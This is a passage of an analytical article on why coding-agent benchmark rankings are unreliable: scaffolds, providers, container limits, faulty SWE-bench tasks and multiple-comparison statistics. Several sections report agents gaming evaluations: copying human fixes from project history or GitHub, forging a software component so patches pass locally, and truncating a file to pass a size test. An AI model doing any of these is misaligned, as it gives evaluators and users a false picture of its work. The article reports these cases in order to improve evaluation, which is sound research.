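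The evidence suggests that swapping one mature scaffold for another usually changes the pass rate by a few points, but occasionally by much more when a scaffold works badly with a particular model. A model can also have the same pass rate in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of writing computer games, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 18 of 47 tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex CLI, but only ten were the same. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of that mismatch came from the scaffold.

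### When the scaffold decides the winner

A scaffold that raised every model's score by the same amount would leave a ranking intact. The order changes when a scaffold suits one model better than another, as happened with two of the models in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. The table gives the number of tasks each solved out of 45, averaged over two runs:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
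| HY4-Preview | 25 (56%) | 22.5 (50%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 (46%) | 27 (60%) |
| Leader | HY4-Preview by 10 points | DeepSeek by 10 points |

HY4-Preview ranks first in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek ranks first in OpenCode. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would find the same order on a repeat run. Averaged over the two scaffolds, the models are tied at 23.75 tasks. They are also tied in Claude Code, at 23.5.

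Still, each lead is only four or five tasks, and this is the clearest reversal among the 21 possible pairs of models, so chance has probably exaggerated it. On the larger set of tasks, which HY4-Preview did not run, DeepSeek's advantage in OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent fell from 14 points to less than 2. There is some evidence that the general pattern is real, because the gaps between OpenCode and each of the other scaffolds varied more across the seven models than chance would predict, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019 before correction for multiple tests.

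### Cost and safety

The evidence on cost is more consistent. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

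Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A light scaffold doesn't always use fewer tokens overall, because the model may need more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

Providers usually charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache. If a scaffold and a provider don't work well together, the provider may not reuse the cached text and may charge the higher price. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because of this caching problem. Terminal-Bench reports a similar problem when Claude Code runs open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

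For safety, the scaffold may matter even more, because it can stop a harmful action before it happens. The scaffold that Fan and colleagues built blocks file operations outside the project, refuses to overwrite a file that the model hasn't read, and decides whether to allow an action, ask about it or deny it. A model that tries to delete the wrong files would look safe in this scaffold but dangerous in one without these checks. Fan and colleagues kept the permission rules fixed, so their study doesn't measure the effect of changing them. To compare fairly how often models cause damage, evaluators need to give every model the same permissions, and should count blocked attempts as well as completed ones.

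### The provider

Any firm with enough hardware can host a model whose weights are public, and the results can vary widely. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the results for GLM-4.6 at 15 providers: the best scored around 80% and the worst below 40%. This was not a coding test, but most of the faults Epoch found could affect coding as well:

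- Some providers returned empty replies, or cut them off before the token limit.
- Some had a lower token limit than they advertised. Others openly had limits too low for the test, and Epoch left them out.
- Some dropped a setting on the way. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort from OpenRouter for the model GPT-OSS, so low, medium and high effort scored the same.
- Some rejected requests because too many had arrived at once.

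Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If GLM-4.6 gave the right answer in 80% of its complete replies, a score of 40% would mean half the requests had failed. The model itself could have been equally good at both providers. Epoch normally makes sure no such errors remain in its published scores.

These faults affect a coding agent more because it calls the model many times in a run. If 1% of calls fail and each failure ends the run because the scaffold doesn't retry the call, an agent that needs 30 calls would finish only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of its runs. Its pass^5 would be 22% even on a task the model would otherwise always solve. A scaffold that retries failed calls would avoid most of this loss, so a model's measured reliability can depend on how well the scaffold handles a provider's faults.

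Providers can also quantise a model, which means reducing its numerical precision. Developers often release each parameter as a 16-bit number. Rounding it to 8 or 4 bits saves memory and usually makes the model faster, but slightly changes its calculations at every step. Epoch's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this rounding. Epoch notes that detecting it from outside requires a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's software, and control over settings such as the random seed, which many providers don't offer. Studies of the same model can also differ in precision. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 4-bit weights, while *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran it at 16 bits.

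The format of the requests can also affect a model's score. According to Epoch, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, and the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. A likely reason is that some formats discard the model's earlier reasoning between steps.

Epoch suggests using the developer's service as a reference, although evaluators with private benchmarks may not want to send their tasks to the developer. Any hosted service can also vary with server load, even for identical requests.

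### The test machine

A coding agent installs software, compiles programs and runs tests, so the machine it uses affects what it can do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that the company began after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. In Anthropic's runs, as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

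Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. A container has separate settings for the amount the system reserves for it and the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's system was more lenient.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit at all. It gives figures for three of them:

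| Limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory must therefore have helped the model in runs that would not have crashed, or let it try approaches that were impossible with less memory.

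One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and can succeed under a strict memory limit. A fair comparison requires giving every model the same machine, but a small machine still favours models that use less memory.

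Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If these runs varied about as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error of that difference would be about 1 point, so the increase could be chance. However, the scores did rise with each increase in memory.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their machines. It has also noticed, but not formally measured, that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high.

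### Time and memory limits on slower reasoning

A time limit can penalize high-effort reasoning when the provider is slow. Suppose a model writes 15,000 tokens per run at low effort and 60,000 at high effort, and each run is limited to 30 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, writing takes 5 minutes at low effort and 20 at high effort, so both can finish. If the provider is busy and the speed halves, the low-effort run takes 10 minutes, but the high-effort run needs 40 and fails. The evaluator would then record a drop in the quality of high-effort reasoning that was caused entirely by the slower server.

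The scaffold can also use up time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, each step with the two locally hosted Qwen models took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other scaffolds, because of how Claude Code interacted with the server's cache. The researchers gave Claude Code twice the time limit on most of those runs. When they tested a longer limit for OpenCode on the hard tasks, it removed every timeout but changed the number of passes by only one. Timeouts are often concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway, so an evaluator has to rerun the timed-out runs with more time to find out how much the limit affected the results.

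Memory limits affect higher-effort runs less directly. The reasoning runs on the provider's hardware and uses almost no memory on the test machine. But a model at higher effort may run more tests and try more approaches, and each memory-heavy command is another chance to exceed the limit. If each has a 1% chance of getting the container killed, a run with six such commands is lost 6% of the time and a run with twelve is lost 11% of the time. This penalty is hypothetical, since Anthropic's published figures don't separate effort levels.

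### A common scaffold or each model's own product

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use when they compare models from different companies. CAIS runs every model in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that works only through the command line, because it considers a uniform set-up fairer than using each developer's own scaffold. If the provider, settings and machine also match, a difference in scores comes from the models or from how well each model suits the scaffold.

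That last possibility is the main objection. A scaffold with only a command line probably favours models that are good at writing shell commands, as the results from Fan and colleagues suggest. Training can make a model depend even more on a particular scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models trained on one scaffold's runs scored up to 29 points lower in another. A low score in a common scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to how the model performs in the product its customers use.

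Using one company's product for every model can still handicap other companies' models if the evaluator doesn't adjust the settings. *kw-bench* (2026) lists what its developers had to change to run a DeepSeek model in Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code had no record of the size of the model's context window. Codex assumed a window of at most 272,000 tokens instead of a million, and its usual way of compacting the conversation worked only through OpenAI's service.

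The alternative is to test each model in its developer's own product, such as Claude Code for Claude or Codex for GPT. This is closer to what a buyer gets, but it mixes the effects of the model, the scaffold and often other settings. *Skill Roulette* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude Code ran Sonnet 5.5 at medium reasoning effort by default, while Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low. Comparing the two products as shipped would therefore also compare two effort levels.

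Some leading models may gain little from their developer's own scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not significant after correction. Conn cites Terminal-Bench's published figures for version 2.1, in which changing the scaffold at a fixed reasoning effort moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 2.8. Differences of that size could still reverse the order of two closely matched models.

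Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products to find out what the best systems can do. A firm choosing between two subscriptions should test the two products as it would use them, and doesn't need to know how much of the difference comes from the model or the scaffold. A firm that has built its own scaffold should test the models in that one. Showing that one model is more reliable than another in general requires testing every model in each of several scaffolds. *Skill Roulette* does this with two models, testing each in both companies' products and in two independent scaffolds. This design quickly becomes expensive. Testing seven models in three scaffolds, with two runs of each combination, takes 42 full runs of the benchmark.

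## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and weak tests

Even when two models use the same scaffold, provider and test machine, a benchmark can grade them wrongly because some of its tasks are faulty. Four faults are common:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests reject some correct patches | Lowers it |
| The description omits something the tests require | Lowers it, unless the model guesses or remembers the missing detail |
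| The tests accept some wrong patches | Raises it |
| The answer is in the training data, or within reach during the run | Raises it |

The faults can combine. If a task description omits a requirement, a model that saw the human fix in training can pass, while another model fails with equally good code because it hadn't seen the fix.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

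OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% (82) of these tasks. In 49, the tests required details of the human fix that other correct fixes might not share. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one human fix resolved three issues with a mathematical function. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

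The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 struggled with them, so faulty tasks are likely to be overrepresented. The 82 tasks it found faulty make up 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't review the other 362.

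One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the type of each value. The human fix adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name even though it isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that draws correct diagrams but uses a different name for the helper fails with an import error.

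### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

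In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the types of fault the agents had identified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes this figure as the rate at which the two reviews agreed. Agreement on whether the tasks were faulty at all was higher, and "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. The reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of faulty tasks could be higher.

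"Broken" also includes tasks whose tests are too weak. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this as the main fault more often than any other, and the agents did so on 4.1%. These tasks tend to raise scores, so the 30% does not measure how much faults lower scores.

### Whether other audits agree

OpenAI has an interest in which of these benchmarks people trust, because its models compete on them. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. GPT-5.5 had also done unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro in one index, scoring 31 points against 64 to 84 on other tests. On the other hand, OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified itself, and it reported that its own model had memorised answers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't publish its individual verdicts, so outsiders can't check them.

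*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides the best independent check for overly strict tests. The researchers asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's tests, and flagged the task only if both answered no. On 206 tasks where human audits and earlier results had already suggested whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

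The researchers then had Claude loosen the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison they also made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests now passed. The difference suggests that many of the original failures were unfair. But some of the 61% are probably still wrong, and Claude was also one of the two models that flagged the tests.

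Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, has since released a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but it includes 247 tasks where the main change was to the grading program or the container. Many of those changes only stopped the grader from running unrelated tests. Another 21 cases were miscellaneous. The remaining 212 tasks (29%) had faults in the description or the tests, which is close to OpenAI's figure, though the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

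*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had warned about the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it. The author audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required incorrect behaviour. The project's developers had accidentally made an "is not one of" condition work like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before they fixed the mistake. A commenter who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

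These audits use different definitions, and most rely partly on language models. Even so, they all found faults in a substantial minority of tasks, so the problem OpenAI reported is real.

### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS* to find wrong patches that had passed the original tests. They first wrote tests for code that the human fix affected but the original tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to reject them. The top 30 leaderboard entries had 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of them.

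One Django task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other values to text. Those patches fail the extra test, which uses a password that isn't text. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, asks only for a change in how Django passes the password, so the extra test is arguably too strict. The researchers manually identified 53 tasks whose new tests were too closely tied to the human fix, and corrected those tests. Leaving out these tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%.

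*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure. An AI agent examined each passing patch and wrote tests for requirements the patch seemed to violate. A test counted only if the human fix passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent confirmed that the task description required the behaviour. By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's patches were wrong in 7.6% of its 805 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% of its 751 passing runs on SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench Verified figure may be lower than the earlier one because of the stricter procedure, the newer model, or both.

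### Leaked answers

Models can learn the answers from public code during training. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. Given part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix for the Django login task described at the start. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated word for word a comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced a third fix from little more than the task's ID.

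A model's ability to recite some fixes doesn't show how much memory raised its score. GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible is a better clue. If it solved all of them from memory, memory added 6 points to its score. In a similar case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

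A model may also find the answer during the run. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol read human fixes in the project's history. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a similar study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

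The 63% greatly overstates the effect of copying on the score. Those runs account for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without help. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked the site.

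### How models scored 80% when 30% of tasks were broken

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Hyrax treats about 70% as a "noise ceiling". If that figure is right, a model can score 80.3% only by passing some broken tasks.

A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, leaving 482, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 69 tasks, but even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 of the 180 tasks with other faults.

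This is quite plausible, because a strict test doesn't make a task impossible. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 entries solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the other tasks. A model may choose the same details as the human programmer by chance, infer them from nearby code, remember them, or copy them. The 80.3% is compatible with OpenAI's audit, but it doesn't mean the model wrote correct patches for 80% of the tasks.

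Repairing the tasks raised the highest score that systems could reach. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 repaired descriptions, 18 of them for tasks that every configuration had failed before the repair. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. One task required an app's name without its ".app" ending, and all five systems tested on it succeeded once the description included that requirement.

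The 99.4% may still include wrong patches, because the repairs mainly removed faults that lowered scores. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with weak tests but wrote almost no new tests. Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of the passing runs they checked on the original version.

### What faults do to reliability metrics

A task that no patch can pass lowers the pass rate but raises outcome consistency, because the model fails every time. The erratic model from the earlier example has a 60% chance of solving any task. Suppose it always reports 60% confidence, and that 30% of the tasks reject every patch:

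| | All tasks sound | 30% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 42% |
| pass^5 | 8% | 5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Both columns show the same model. Including the faulty tasks makes it look more consistent and also overconfident, because the benchmark marks some of its correct patches as wrong.

Strict tests can also make a steady model look erratic. If a model fixes a bug every time but uses the function name the test requires in only half its runs, its true outcome consistency on that task is 0 and its pass^5 is 3%. Weak tests, by contrast, can hide a mistake that the model repeats in every run.

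Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all the airline tasks in τ-bench with their results on the 26 without known errors. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26, and predictability and safety were better for nearly every agent. Calibration improved most, as they expected, because the full set of tasks had penalised agents for being confident in correct answers.

Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Removing tasks that an agent always failed would lower its consistency, while removing tasks that it passed by luck would raise it, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. Robustness is a ratio of two accuracies, and an impossible task lowers both in the same proportion, so removing it leaves the ratio unchanged. The 26 remaining tasks may also be easier than the 24 removed ones, which could explain some of the improvement.

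### When faults change the order

A task that every model fails, or every model passes, doesn't change how the models rank, but it makes differences between them harder to detect. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a 10-point lead on the sound tasks shrinks to 7 points overall, and detecting it takes about 40% more full runs than on a benchmark of the same size with no faulty tasks.

Models' ranking can change when the same fault affects their scores differently. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have overly strict tests. Model A solves 60 of the 80 sound tasks and 2 of the faulty ones, for a score of 62%. Model B solves 56 sound tasks but has memorized enough old code to pass 10 faulty ones, so it ranks higher, with 66%.

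Faults in the grading program can also affect models differently. In the original SWE-bench Pro, the grader couldn't add its own tests if a patch had edited certain data files that the tests also changed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs to this fault. In one of these tasks, every correct patch updates such a file, so the grader could fail a correct patch.

Audits often report how many leaderboard entries changed rank, but neighbouring scores are so close that almost any correction moves most entries. If all the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the top 30 entries would change rank, some by as many as 10 places. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, all 30 moved. UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests, moved 24 of the 30 even though it lowered the average score by only 0.7 points.

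The rank correlation is more informative, since it equals 1 if the order stays the same. It was 0.98 with UTBoost and 0.82 with the tests from Yu and colleagues. The order therefore stayed broadly the same, but Yu and colleagues' tests changed it at the top. The leading entry fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the runner-up fell only from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead.

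### New tasks and private tasks

Newly written tasks can't be in a model's training data, at least at first. DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch for this reason. But Yao and colleagues judged that 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE violated the task description. In one case, the test checked that a compressed file was smaller than another, and the patch passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

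This percentage can't be compared directly with the 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified, because the runs come from different models and the tasks are longer. It also depends on the audit method. A cheaper version of the same audit rejected 64% of the passing runs on DeepSWE, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections. Even so, new tasks don't guarantee strong tests.

Keeping tasks private protects them for longer but prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. Ganhotra cites Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but published no results for other companies' models and no details of how it chose or checked the tasks. Private tasks work better for a firm that tests models on its own code, because the firm can inspect every failure.

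### Leakage checks

An evaluator can prevent copying during a run by removing the project's history and blocking the internet. For the new version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only the model's provider. When they left the network open, the agent contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

They also move each patch to a fresh container before grading it. Some agents that couldn't download a software component forged one on their own machine. Their patches passed there but failed in the fresh container, which didn't have the forged component.

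The researchers acknowledge that these measures don't affect what a model remembers from training. Developers have their own checks for memorisation, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still publish their SWE-bench Pro scores, with notes that mention the problem. Altered versions of the tasks can provide another check.

### Repairs and a second score

Repairing a task usually means adding the missing requirement to the description, which is difficult to do without giving away the solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks rejected a valid alternative fix. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the paper's checks. For SWE-bench Pro, after the first group of engineers corrected a description, another engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the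 human fix wrote a solution from it. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the tests.

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Per-task results would be even more useful, because readers could recalculate the ranking after each new audit. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an automated audit in which removing faulty tasks raised the average *SWE-bench Verified* score by 9.9% and changed the ranking.

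If one model leads another on both the full set and the cleaned subset, the known faults probably don't explain its lead. But the subset has fewer tasks, so its scores are less precise, and the way auditors choose it can favour particular models. Dan and colleagues looked for faults in SWE-bench Pro by examining failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found 39 suspect tasks that comparing the descriptions with the tests had missed. This search was less likely to find a test that unfairly rejected only Gemini's solutions. Claude Opus 5 leads the new version, but Kimi K3, which wasn't part of the search, scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so any advantage from being included was not decisive.

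## From scores to a ranking

Sorting scores always produces an order, even if the configurations are equally good. An evaluator has to work out which parts of that order the results support. If each configuration has several scores, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine them.

### An order made by chance

Suppose ten configurations are identical, and an evaluator gives each one full run of SWE-bench Verified. Their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies 1.54 below it. The expected distance from first to last is therefore

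2 × 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 4.6 points

The winning configuration will look about 2.3 points better than it is. If the evaluator repeats the experiment, that configuration has only a one in ten chance of winning again.

Chance also affects the order when the configurations do differ. If each configuration's true pass rate were exactly one point above the next, any two neighbours would still be ranked in the wrong order 32% of the time.

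### Testing many pairs

A gap of 4.2 points between two configurations, each run once in full, is significant if the evaluator chose the pair in advance. But among ten identical configurations, the expected gap between first and last is more than 4.2 points. Ten configurations form 45 pairs, and if all ten are identical, at least one pair would pass the usual test by chance in about 60% of experiments. To keep that risk at 5%, the evaluator would need to require a gap of 6.7 points.

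Twelve configurations form 66 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a p-value must be below 0.05/66, or about 0.00076. Holm's version detects slightly more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/66, the next smallest with 0.05/65, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Both methods limit the chance of finding even one false difference to 5%.

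The stricter threshold requires more runs. Detecting a 2-point gap between two configurations on a fixed set of tasks takes nine full runs of each at the usual threshold, but about 20 at a threshold of 0.00076. Making fewer comparisons reduces the number of runs needed. A firm that only wants to know whether any of 11 alternatives beats its current model needs 11 tests instead of 66, so it can use a threshold of 0.0045.

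### Rank intervals and tied groups

Shaw applied Holm's correction to GenIaC-SecBench, the benchmark that counts scanner findings per resource in cloud infrastructure files. Of the 66 pairs of configurations, 10 differed significantly on simple tasks and 9 on complex ones. (Phi3 had no measurable density on simple tasks, so only 55 pairs were testable there.)

When the twelve configurations are sorted by median density, no two neighbours differ significantly on either group of tasks, so the results don't support a strict order. No pair of configurations, neighbouring or not, differs significantly on both groups.

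A rank interval shows how much of the order the tests support. A configuration's best possible rank is one plus the number of configurations that significantly beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of configurations minus the number it significantly beats. For the 11 configurations with results on simple tasks, Shaw's tests and densities give these intervals, where rank 1 is the lowest density:

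| | Median density | Beats | Loses to | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.00 | 4 | 0 | 1 to 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.37 | 3 | 0 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 3.83 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 11 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 10 |
| llama3 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.00 | 0 | 2 | 3 to 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted reasoning | 4.00 | 0 | 3 | 4 to 11 |
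| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.40 | 0 | 1 | 2 to 11 |
| Mistral | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 11 |
| GPT-4o | 6.88 | 0 | 4 | 5 to 11 |

Seven of the eleven could rank first, and seven could rank last. The results do support weaker claims, such as that GPT-4o is not among the best four and that GPT-5 at high effort is not among the worst four. The wide interval for llama3 reflects a lack of evidence, so it doesn't show that the model writes safe files.

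The configurations can't be sorted into separate groups of equals because the groups overlap. GPT-5 at high effort beats the standard version of Claude Opus 4.6, but neither differs significantly from the version with extended thinking. Statisticians often give each group a letter and mark two configurations as tied if they share one. The version with extended thinking would get both A and B, while the other two would get one each.

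On complex tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 differs significantly from both versions of GPT-5. Its median density is lower than theirs, at 0.49 against 1.25 and 1.00, but its mean is slightly higher. Ranking the three by mean density would therefore put Sonnet last, even though it does better on a typical task.

### Missing results

Models sometimes refuse a task, crash or run out of tokens, and how an evaluator counts these runs can decide a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 56 of the other 80. Its pass rate is 70% if the evaluator drops the refused tasks and 56% if they count as failures. Model B attempts all 100 tasks and solves 62, so it ranks below A under the first rule and above it under the second. If B solved 57 of the 80 tasks that A attempted (71%), then A led under the first rule only because it had skipped the harder tasks.

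Shaw discarded files that the model had not finished, because a scanner can accept a file that breaks off early and report few findings in it. This makes sense for measuring density, but a user who asked for the file would have nothing to deploy, so a reliability ranking should count it as a failure. Four of the complex files remained unfinished even with a limit of 128,000 output tokens.

*Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, ranks coding agents. Errors, timeouts and refusals score zero. The firm also publishes the share of attempts that ended in a refusal, which shows the most that refusals could have lowered a score. If 2% of a model's attempts ended in a refusal, refusals lowered its score by at most two points.

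Two of the firm's rules can still hide unreliability. If the provider's safety system blocks an attempt, the firm repeats it up to ten times and leaves the abandoned attempts out of the published rate. A provider that blocked half of all requests at random would appear to block almost none. Some agents switch to another model after a refusal, and the firm scores the finished attempt like any other, so the result can combine the work of two models.

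Missing results can also make a statistical test impossible. Friedman's test, a common choice for comparing several models, ranks the models on each task and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would predict. The test needs a result from every model on every task included. Shaw had no task with usable results from all twelve configurations, so the test could not be run.

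Shaw instead used the Skillings-Mack test, which ranks the configurations that have a result on each task and gives the missing ones the middle rank. If ten of twelve have results, they receive ranks 1 to 10 and the other two each receive 5.5. The test also adjusts for the number of configurations ranked on each task. The differences were statistically significant on both simple and complex tasks (p < 0.000000001), but the test can't show which configurations differ.

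The neutral rank is fair if results are missing for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a network fault. But it would favor a model that produces nothing on the tasks that are hardest for it. Shaw recommends tests of this kind for most large comparisons because some results are usually missing. However, on simple tasks, phi3 alone was enough to rule out Friedman's test, which might have worked on the other eleven configurations.

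### Composite scores

Many leaderboards combine several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, in the version introduced in November 2026, is the plain average of three:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 tasks that ask for changes to real projects.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks at the command line.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how a codebase works.

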